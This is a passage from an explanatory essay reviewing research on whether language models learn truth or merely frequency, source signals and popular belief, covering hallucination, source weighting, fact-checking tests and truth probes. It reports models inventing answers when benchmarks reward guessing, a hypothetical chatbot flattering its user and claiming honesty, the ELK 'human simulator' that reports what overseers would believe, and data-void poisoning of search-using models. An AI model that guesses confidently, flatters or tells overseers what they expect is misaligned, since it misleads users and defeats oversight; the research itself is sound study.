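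At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players below 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes additional random blunders, which a vote removes, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random blunders. They found that the moves people played in common positions varied less in the data that included stronger players, which fits this explanation. However, the evidence comes from three groups of players, and they could measure variety only in positions that occurred many times, such as openings.

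Low temperature helped most in a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, it raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. A vote is most useful where many players would blunder in different ways. The researchers stress that they found only that low temperature removes errors, and no evidence that a model could devise a solution beyond a human expert's ability.

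A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes this removal of errors from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. One is selection, where the model takes each answer from the people who know the subject. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two sources, a model can beat both at a temperature of 1 only if the source that is better on a question also tends to write more about it.

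Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% of the time on the other's. If both write equally about the two subjects, a model that matches the frequencies of their statements is right 60% of the time, the same as each of them. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model is right 78% of the time, and nobody has to identify the expert. Real corpora should have this advantage in chemistry, where chemists write most of the text, but less of it in subjects like nutrition, about which non-experts write a great deal.

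The other way is generalization, in which the model combines facts that no single source contains together. If one source names a company's founder and another gives that person's birthplace, the model may be able to produce the birthplace of the company's founder.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three with made-up facts about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts:

- **Removing errors:** Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. After training on 100 such experts, a model was right more than 80% of the time at a temperature of zero.
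- **Selection:** Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mainly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.
- **Generalization:** The model was nearly perfect on single facts, but answered only 34% of questions that required combining two facts from different experts, where a crude shortcut would answer 20%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60%.

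The first result is a striking example of a minority of true statements winning a vote. The second probably overstates the benefit of selection. The paper presents selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but the researchers seem to have given its simulated experts false beliefs at random, so a vote would have removed many of the experts' errors anyway.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

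None of this shows whether training favors true statements for any reason other than how often they appear. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by making true and false statements equally common. He trained models from scratch on step-by-step solutions to math problems, such as factoring expressions and solving equations. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

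The wrong solutions are of two main kinds. Some contain a random error, such as simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. Others apply the same false rule to every problem of a given type, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*. True and false solutions have the same format, so the format doesn't show which source is reliable.

To measure preference, Krestnikov lists every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced for a problem and calculates

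share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + the sum of *P*(false) over all the wrong solutions).

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%, since half of the solutions in the corpus are correct. A score reliably above 50% means the model favors the correct solution more than its frequency would explain.

| Parameters | Random errors | One consistent false rule | Learnable choice of error |
|---|---|---|---|
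| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | – |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | – |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | – |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | – |
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

(The three largest models had a different design and a bigger corpus, and Krestnikov tested them on new problems. Their figures cover only problems whose solutions all have the same length.)

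When the errors are random, the 86-million-parameter model gives the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, nine points more than matching frequencies would. A second corpus with a different generator gave 59.4%. When the errors follow a consistent false rule, models of every size give the correct solution no more probability than the false one. The scores slightly below 50% are mostly due to the false solutions being a little shorter, since shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the 86-million-parameter model scored 49.3%.

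Small models spread some of their probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in the corpus, so the very low scores of the smallest models don't mean that they prefer errors. On a related corpus with no false solutions, the smallest model gave the correct one a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov therefore regards the preference as established at 86 million parameters but not below, although on the second corpus it already appeared at 12 million.

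The result seems to depend on whether a model can predict the error. In one experiment, the false answer to a multiplication problem was the true product plus a number from a fixed list of ten, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which one. A model can learn this pattern, and the share of correct answers fell to about 44%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was around 49%. When the choice followed a formula that no model managed to learn, the share was above 50% again, as it was for random errors.

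At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still beat the particular false one that the corpus would have used, by 65% to 35%, so it would be wrong to conclude that the models came to favor the learnable falsehood. The overall share was below 50% because the model also gave probability to the other possible errors. Krestnikov says he cannot tell from his data whether the models moved toward the false system or only became less confident in the true one.

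The models did favor the truth over one consistent false rule, which added the same constant to the first product in a problem and left the rest of the solution correct. The correct share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. It may matter that most of the false solution follows ordinary arithmetic. Still, the result shows that consistency alone doesn't guarantee that models will favor a falsehood as often as the truth.

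When one side appears even modestly more often than the other, the model usually favors it. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of cases when 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, and in 90% of cases when 80% did. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, matching frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 20%, but an 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%. The correct solution can then easily be more probable than any single error, because the errors share the remaining 64%.

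An earlier version of the paper made stronger claims because it relied on pair accuracy, which is how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. This measure is misleading when errors can take several forms. If a model gives 50% to the correct solution and divides the other 50% equally among ten errors, each error gets 5%, so pair accuracy is 100% even though the correct solution is no more probable than the errors combined. At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy was 87.4%, while the correct solution's share of the probability was 59.0%.

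Krestnikov withdrew three claims as a result:

- **Models resist a false system more strongly the more complicated it is.** When he used two false rules at random instead of one, pair accuracy jumped from 47% to 79%, but the share went from 47.9% to 47.8%. Lengthening the list of constants in a single false rule from 1 to 64 didn't raise the share either.
- **Models prefer consistent falsehoods to the truth.** The difference came from the length of the solutions.
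- **The preference for truth exists at every size.**

Pair accuracy does bear on what a model outputs, since a model at low temperature outputs the most probable answer. When the models had to solve new problems themselves, those whose training data included random errors did better at every size than those whose data included a consistent false rule. At 86 million parameters, they solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5%. Some of that advantage probably arises because random errors spread probability across many wrong answers, so each one competes less with the correct answer.

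In a smaller test, Krestnikov took Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names consistently throughout half of the text, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models gave the true paragraph the higher probability only 46% to 49% of the time. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the text with swapped names is as consistent as the original, but training could fail to correct an internally consistent myth for the same reason.

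In these experiments, training favored what the model could predict, which gave truth an advantage when errors were unpredictable. This is good evidence against the idea that next-token prediction favors truth itself. It is weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, which are far larger and learn from documents that cross-reference each other. Real documents also differ in style and source, and Krestnikov deliberately excluded those differences.

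### Facts that hardly anyone mentions

A model can also get an undisputed fact wrong if too few sources mention it. Most of the knowledge in web-scale corpora appears only rarely, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026).

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much repetition a model needs to learn a fact. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents in the corpus that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly with around ten such documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. The count is rough, since only a third of a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant contained enough information to answer the question.

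People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so those documents had probably made the first model more accurate.

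They argue that a bigger corpus would not help much, because facts that are rare in one corpus tend to be rare in others. They estimated from the trend in BLOOM models that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Letting the model retrieve documents was more promising, since one relevant page may then be enough. This matters for the middle claim because two ships' logs may settle when a lighthouse was lit, but a model is unlikely to remember two documents among billions, so it would have to search for them.

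When models don't know a fact, they often make something up or confuse a rare fact with a more popular one, as *RPDR* (2026) describes, which is worse than leaving a blank. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

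Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that next-token prediction makes such errors likely even if every statement in the corpus is true. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. But it learns that text often states the birthdays of little-known people. To predict text well, it must give some probability to statements of birthdays it has never seen, and it can only guess the dates.

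How often this happens depends on how many birthdays are missing from the corpus. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that number from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further statements will be about people whose birthday isn't in the sample. A model that has finished training on next-token prediction should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The precise bound in the 2025 paper subtracts about one percentage point for a billion examples, plus a term for how poorly calibrated the model is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements to which it gives a 70% probability are true.

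The main assumption here is that the model is calibrated. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make up a birthday, but it would predict text badly. Kalai and colleagues argue that next-token prediction tends to produce well-calibrated models, because a systematically overconfident model could lower its penalty by adjusting its probabilities. Post-training lacks this pressure toward calibration and could teach a model to admit ignorance.

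"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models often fail to admit uncertainty because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

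They propose stating a required level of confidence *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 90%.

At least one prominent test, AA-Omniscience, now penalizes wrong answers but not refusals to answer. It asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the current version with a score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial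 Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Models have therefore learned many more obscure facts in a year than the older research suggested they would.

The models still differ in what they do when they don't know the answer. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which would be more than half of the questions it fails to get right. The figure is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and Martindale (2026) put the model's low rate of invented answers in the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*. The next-best developer's entry is LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model evidently doesn't need to know much to avoid making things up, as long as its developers have trained it to decline.

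## How models come to favour some sources over others

A truth discovery program calculates how reliable each source is. Next-token prediction includes no such step, but a model might learn to do something similar as a by-product. During training, it might learn claims from some sources more readily than from others. After training, a chatbot that searches the web might rely on some of the pages it finds more than others. A model could be good at one of these and bad at the other, so researchers have tested them separately.

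### Learning to trust a meaningless tag

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, looked for the effect during training. They further trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about famous people, such as what Cleopatra did (she was a queen). They replaced most of the names with random strings, or aliases, so a question might ask what "xyz" did. Separate documents defined the aliases. Each definition consisted of one of two random six-character tags, an alias and a name.

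Definitions with one tag were always true, and definitions with the other were always false. If a definition with the first tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. If a definition with the second tag identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc fitted somebody else. The tags had no meaning of their own, so the model could only learn which to trust from how well each tag's definitions helped it predict the answers.

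In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions. Then they asked it about the people behind the new aliases. Its answers matched the definition more often when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions.

The second stage did not reward the model for treating the tags differently. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the reliable kind more when it answered questions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. This result suggests how models could do better than matching frequencies. A model could learn to predict a falsehood accurately in the documents that contain it, yet make little use of it elsewhere.

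The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, and it grew with size. That is partly because the experiment relies on facts that small models may not know, such as that Socrates didn't live in the UK. In a much simpler version with numbers instead of people, a tiny model trained from scratch also showed the effect, but weakly.

The researchers also varied how often the tags were right. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and absorbed the definitions that fitted the answers. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model relied more on the tags than on whether a definition fitted the answers. Relying on a source that is nearly always right is reasonable, but it led the model to absorb false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had seen answers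 that contradicted the false ones.

One result remains unexplained. The researchers included definitions with a third tag that was new to the model. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. If it had simply learned to favour the reliable tag, the opposite should have happened. It may mostly have learned to discount the unreliable tag, but that would only explain equal performance on the other two. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

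They also cannot fully explain the main effect. They found that, after the first stage, the weight changes that help a model predict a definition with the reliable tag are more similar to those that help it answer the matching questions. Learning the definition therefore also improves the answers. The model probably does not look up the tag when it answers. In the standard setup, a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could not tell which tag an alias's definition had carried.

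### Newspapers and novels

Real documents rarely come with tags, but they do have a style, and a model may have learned during its original training that some styles are more informative than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this with biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, covering their date and place of birth, university, major and employer. In one comparison, five newspaper-style texts gave one set of facts and five novel-style texts gave the other. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on all the texts, then checked which version of each fact it gave a higher probability.

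| Preferred style | Other style | Share of comparisons won by the preferred style |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |

Both versions appeared equally often, and the model could not have known the right answers already because the people did not exist, so with no preference each style would win about half the time. Newspapers beat novels 80.1% of the time for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. To check whether newspapers won because the short test sentences resembled newspaper prose, the researchers rewrote those sentences in the style of a novel. Newspapers still won 64.8% of the time.

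The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, and it also appeared in two Chinese models trained on Chinese versions of the texts. It was much stronger in one English model (77.3%) than in the others, perhaps because the developers had trained the models on different data.

To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues created new ones. They attributed contradictory biographies of the same people to two groups of made-up newspapers, A and B. For some of these people, the corpus also contained biographies in a neutral style, some of which agreed with A and some with B. For the rest, it contained only one biography from each group. If equal numbers of neutral biographies supported A and B, the model had no preference. If more of them supported A, the model came to prefer A's version even for the people whom no neutral biography described. This could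 happen even when the groups differed only in whether an issue number was above or below 1,000. The researchers could also use this method to cancel or reverse preferences from the model's original training.

Truth discovery programs do something similar when they score a source by how well it fits the current best guesses. This supports the middle claim, because a source's record on some questions can affect how much a model learns from it on others. But that record consists of agreement with the rest of the corpus. If most of the neutral biographies had shared a mistake, the model would have favoured the newspapers that repeated it over the accurate ones. Popular flight websites with bad data misled the truth discovery programs in the same way.

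### The truthful persona

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Nitish Joshi and colleagues propose a related hypothesis, that models learn to recognize truthful writers as a group. Writers who are right about one subject tend to be right about others, and they share other features, such as a formal style or a habit of citing evidence. A model could therefore group them together as a "truthful persona". When the text before an answer suggests such a writer, the model would answer as that writer would, even on subjects that few writers in the group had discussed.

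Joshi and colleagues tested this in several ways and found that, before a model began its answer, a probe of its internal activity could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. This would be expected if the model were already imitating a particular kind of writer, although the probe might also succeed by recognizing the kinds of question that models tend to get wrong. They also found that training a model to give truthful answers on some topics made it more truthful on unrelated ones. This is better evidence because the training did not supply the facts about the new topics, so the model must already have had some of them without using them.

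Their most direct test used arithmetic, with simulated writers who each had their own beliefs, true or false, about what some made-up operations meant. In one corpus, a writer who was right about one operation was usually right about the others. In another, there was no such correlation. Models trained on the first kind of corpus could extend truthfulness to new cases, but those trained on the second could not do so reliably.

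The hypothesis therefore depends partly on how often writers who are accurate on one subject are also accurate on another. A physicist who writes carefully about physics may write just as carefully about nutrition and be wrong. A model that had learned a single truthful persona would treat the physicist as reliable on both subjects, whereas a good truth discovery program would score the physicist's reliability separately for each.

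### Conflicting documents

The documents a chatbot retrieves can contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional entities such as people, buildings and products. For example, two tables might give the same person different nationalities. Because both facts were in plain tables, style could not influence the result.

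The researchers first measured the probability of each answer when the tables had no stated source. They then attributed the tables to fictional sources and measured the change. For example, if an answer's probability rises from 50% to 70% when its table is attributed to a government agency and the other table to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. They presented each pair in both orders because models also tend to favour an answer based on its position.

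The models largely agreed in ranking government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Within a type, they all favored newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and sex had only weak effects. All the models also preferred a fact with any source to one marked as having no source, even if the source was an invented username, which gives almost no evidence of reliability.

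When information from a less credible source was repeated, models could come to prefer it to the version from a more credible source. Several independent weak sources can rightly outweigh a good one, but a source that repeats itself adds no new evidence. Schuster and colleagues developed a form of extra training that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. It worked even for types of source not in the training examples.

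Propagandists already use repetition. According to Lawfare, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week across about 150 sites to dominate search results and influence AI models.

In this experiment, two fictional sources disagreed about a fictional fact, so the models could hardly have found the right answer. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still gave it less than half of the probability, and several gave it less than 3%.

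### Recognizing a bad source and using it anyway

A stricter test is whether a model will refuse to use a bad source when it has nothing better. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, wrote (with the help of GPT-4o) documents in the style of seven sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *The New York Times* through Reddit to fan fiction and anonymous conspiratorial rants. The documents described fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters. In one example, an encyclopedia article gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while in a piece of fan fiction a character remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion. The test has three tasks, and the instructions always told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources:

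- **One bad source:** The model gets a question that only an untrustworthy document answers, and should reply that it doesn't know.
- **A contradiction:** A good and a bad document give different answers, and the model should follow the good one.
- **A summary:** The model has both kinds of document and should leave out anything that appears only in the bad one.

The models did much better at resolving contradictions than at ignoring a lone bad source. When given a lone bad source, every model made errors more than 35% of the time, and most nearly always copied the bad information. Yet all the models could correctly identify the better sources when asked, so the failure is in using this information. Schuster and colleagues found a milder version of the same gap. When they asked models which of two sources was more credible, the answer usually matched how the models resolved conflicts, but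 in 38 of 195 comparisons it was significantly the opposite.

Models that reasoned at length before answering did considerably better on all three tasks, apparently because they could write down a judgment of each source and then take it into account. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini beat the larger GPT-4o, and size made little difference within a family of models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are probably out of date, but a more recent study found a similar benefit from writing out judgments. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 1,000 examples to train four models to assess each document in writing, decide what kind of conflict there was, and only then answer or refuse. The models' refusals scored at most 0.43 before this training and at least 0.83 afterward, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for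 both unnecessary refusals and missing ones.

A chatbot can report that its sources disagree instead of choosing a side or refusing to answer. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to do this. The method splits an answer into separate claims. For each claim, a language model labels every retrieved document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. A claim that mentions both sides scores better, because a document that supports only part of it counts as support. The labels correctly showed whether there was a conflict in 93% of 2,293 test cases.

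The researchers then gave three models 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, along with documents that disagreed. Between 50% and 56% of the models' claims contradicted at least one document without acknowledging it. Instructions to give a balanced answer hardly helped. They lowered the share from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4-Mini, and the strongest version of the instructions raised it for one of the other models.

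A low score on this measure is desirable only if the disagreement deserves a mention. If nine documents put the age of the earth at 4.5 billion years and one puts it at 6,000, the best answer simply gives the first figure, but the method would count that answer as conflicted. Liu and colleagues have a second measure that considers how many documents are on each side, but it gives every document equal weight. The criticism of the models is fair for infinite scrolling, where designers really disagree.

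### Reliability or its usual signs

The experiments on style, rankings and media literacy show that models favour some sources over others, much as an educated person would. They cannot show that these preferences lead to the truth, because the people and agencies in them were invented and there was no fact for the preferred source to be right about. In ordinary text, newspapers are more accurate than novels, so a model that follows the usual signs of reliability will often be right, as people are when they do the same. Testing whether a model follows reliability itself requires cases where a source has those signs but is unreliable, or lacks them but is reliable.

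Popularity is one such case. All 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' study favored more popular sources, although popularity was a poor guide to accuracy in Google's scoring of websites. Style is another. When Ahdritz and Kleiman replaced their synthetic documents with real news articles from Reuters and from unreliable websites, models generally did worse. The researchers suggest that this was because the two kinds of article look alike, whereas a *New York Times* report and a 4chan post do not. (The contradictory facts were still artificial, for example about the color of someone's shirt.)

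Models can also be too suspicious. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) examined genuine entertainment stories that models had judged to be fake. In about two-thirds of 85 such cases, the model's stated reasons were that claims about private lives can't be verified, that entertainment news is untrustworthy as a genre, or both. Some models still rejected the stories after they were rewritten in the style of serious news. In that study, the subject influenced the models more than the style did, and they applied a generalisation about gossip, which is less reliable on average, to stories that were true.

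Institutions with a good record also make mistakes, and a model that ranks them highly will copy those mistakes. In June 2025, *The Telegraph* and other established newspapers reported that transport planes from China had flown into Iran. The airline Cargolux replied that, according to its tracking data, none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. An airline has an interest in denying such a story, but it also knows where its planes are. To weigh its statement properly, a reader has to consider who was in a position to know, which a general ranking of newspapers and companies doesn't show.

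The evidence so far favours the view that models mostly learn the signs of reliability. This could change, since the tag in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment became influential only because it had predicted truth, and richer data could in principle teach finer distinctions, such as which newspaper is good on which subject. But the signs are also becoming easier to fake, because anyone can now use a language model to turn a rumour into a well-spelled report in newspaper style.

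### Tests on live chatbots

Two tests published in August 2026 seem to give opposite impressions of how well chatbots handle false claims in circulation. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed to challenge it in 18 of 120, or 15%.

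NPR used a lenient standard for the search engines, failing a page of results only if all its relevant links led to false information, but the chatbots still did better. The AI summaries that some search engines display above the links failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries were mostly right, but Bing's failed on most of the questions for which they appeared. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context.

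The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported much less encouraging results that month. Starting in February, its staff had asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims they were checking, just before publishing each fact check. They found 39 major errors in five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one of the Gemini models treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and Grok misidentified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

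These results are compatible. Full Fact published a count of errors without the number of answers, so its figures don't give an error rate to compare with NPR's 7%. NPR's questions were also about stories, while 27 of the 33 errors that Full Fact lists from before publication were about pictures or videos. Ranking sources can't help a model that has misidentified a picture or video, and OpenAI said that some of the prompts contained only a link to a social media post. Full Fact also used developer interfaces, which OpenAI and Google both said differ from what ordinary users get. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date.

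Timing probably matters most. Full Fact asked its questions while the claims were still spreading and before it had published its own corrections. NPR used stories that NewsGuard had already identified as false, some of them months old, so a chatbot that searched the web had a better chance of finding a rebuttal. Full Fact's second round of questions supports this explanation. After it had published its fact checks, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture and a miscaptioned Green Party video gave correct answers, and some cited the fact checks. But two Gemini models still treated a fake image of the earth from space as real, and Grok's answer about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, corrected one false statement but wrongly added that he was not the mayor. Google said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the model consistently debunked them, but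 by then the fact checks had been online for some time.

Abu-Fadel also reports a study by Morgan Wack and colleagues of false stories with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of those that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, so their work may not explain the whole difference. But a study described in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also suggests that such work helps models. Models that relied on their built-in knowledge judged claims poorly. Extra reasoning helped only a little, while good evidence selected by someone else helped a great deal.

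When nobody has published a correction, a chatbot may have only the false version to use. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) examined what happens when someone plants false information on a subject that credible sources have not covered. The models gave no warning about the planted content in 73% of the answers that cited or used it. The same failure occurred with the lone bad source in the SMeL Test. Better weighting would not prevent it, because there is no other source to weigh the bad one against. The model would have to detect that its evidence was too weak to support an answer.

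Chatbots are more dependable on well-covered subjects. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested leading models with the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on civic matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None of the models repeated the main false claims on the more sensitive topics. More often, they made the kind of mistake that comes from using a good source for the wrong case, such as giving outdated figures or presenting the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations.

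The quality of the available sources can also differ between languages. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, asked 11 chatbots about the same ten false pro-China claims in English and in Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez, of NewsGuard, attribute the gap to differences in the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language. Ten claims make a small sample, but at least some of the chatbots answered the same question differently in the two languages.

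## Whether models represent what is true or what people say is true

When a chatbot repeats a false claim, it may lack the right answer, or it may contain the right answer but output something else. To find out which, researchers have searched models' internal activity for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. But such a pattern might instead track what most people believe, what sounds true to someone who doesn't know the subject, or what the model's human raters would approve, because these usually correlate with truth.

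All four coincide for "Paris is in France", but any two of them come apart for some statement. The table assumes that raters look things up in ordinary reference works:

| Statement | True | Most people believe it | Sounds true | Raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury | Yes | No | No | Yes |
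| The Danish composer Niels Gade came from Odense | No | No | Yes | No |
| The lighthouse keeper first lit the lamp in 1842 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

(On Mercury, about 176 Earth days pass between one sunrise and the next, but a year takes only 88. Gade came from Copenhagen, and most people have no opinion about him. The lighthouse is the imaginary one whose historians all give the wrong year.)

### Translating and simulating

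*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault in which an AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the picture would look fine even though the diamond was gone. The predictor can forecast that picture correctly only if its calculations account for the tampering. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

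Developers can train the reporter only on cases that people can label with confidence, and two very different reporters would do equally well on these. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into an answer in human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and outputs that. The two give different answers only where people would be fooled, and nobody can supply correct labels for those cases. More training data of the same kind would therefore not distinguish the two reporters. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

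Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, and this one could produce a human simulator, though they do not predict that it will. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical chatbot of this kind. When the user asks if it is completely honest, it says yes. When he asks for a superintelligent insight, it impresses him by blaming all problems on people he already dislikes.

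Next-token prediction creates a similar ambiguity. People wrote most of the corpus, and predicting what they wrote requires information about what they believe. Representing popular belief would therefore help a model predict text, whether or not the model also represents truth.

### How a truth probe works

Each layer of a language model, meaning each stage of its calculation, produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, there are 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. A truth probe takes the activations for a statement and outputs how likely the statement is to be true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend building one as follows:

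1. Collect statements that people have labeled true or false.
2. Run each through the model and record one layer's activations at the final period, when the model has processed the whole statement.
3. Average the activations for the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a "truth direction".
4. For a new statement, subtract the overall average from its activations, multiply each number by the matching number in the truth direction, and add up the products. A positive total means "true".

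Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for an equal number of false ones. The truth direction is (2, −1) and the overall average is (2, 1.5). A new statement at (2.5, 1) differs from the average by (0.5, −0.5). Its total is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, so the probe classifies it as true.

A probe that does well may have found truth or only something that correlates with truth in the labeled statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested an earlier kind of probe, a small neural network, on a model with 33 billion parameters. The probe correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about science, a subject missing from its training data. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. They then added the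 original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to between 53% and 60%. The probe had apparently learned a feature other than truth, perhaps how closely the words in a statement are associated.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to predicting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions would be right without being the uncle's opinions.

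### Searching for truth without labels

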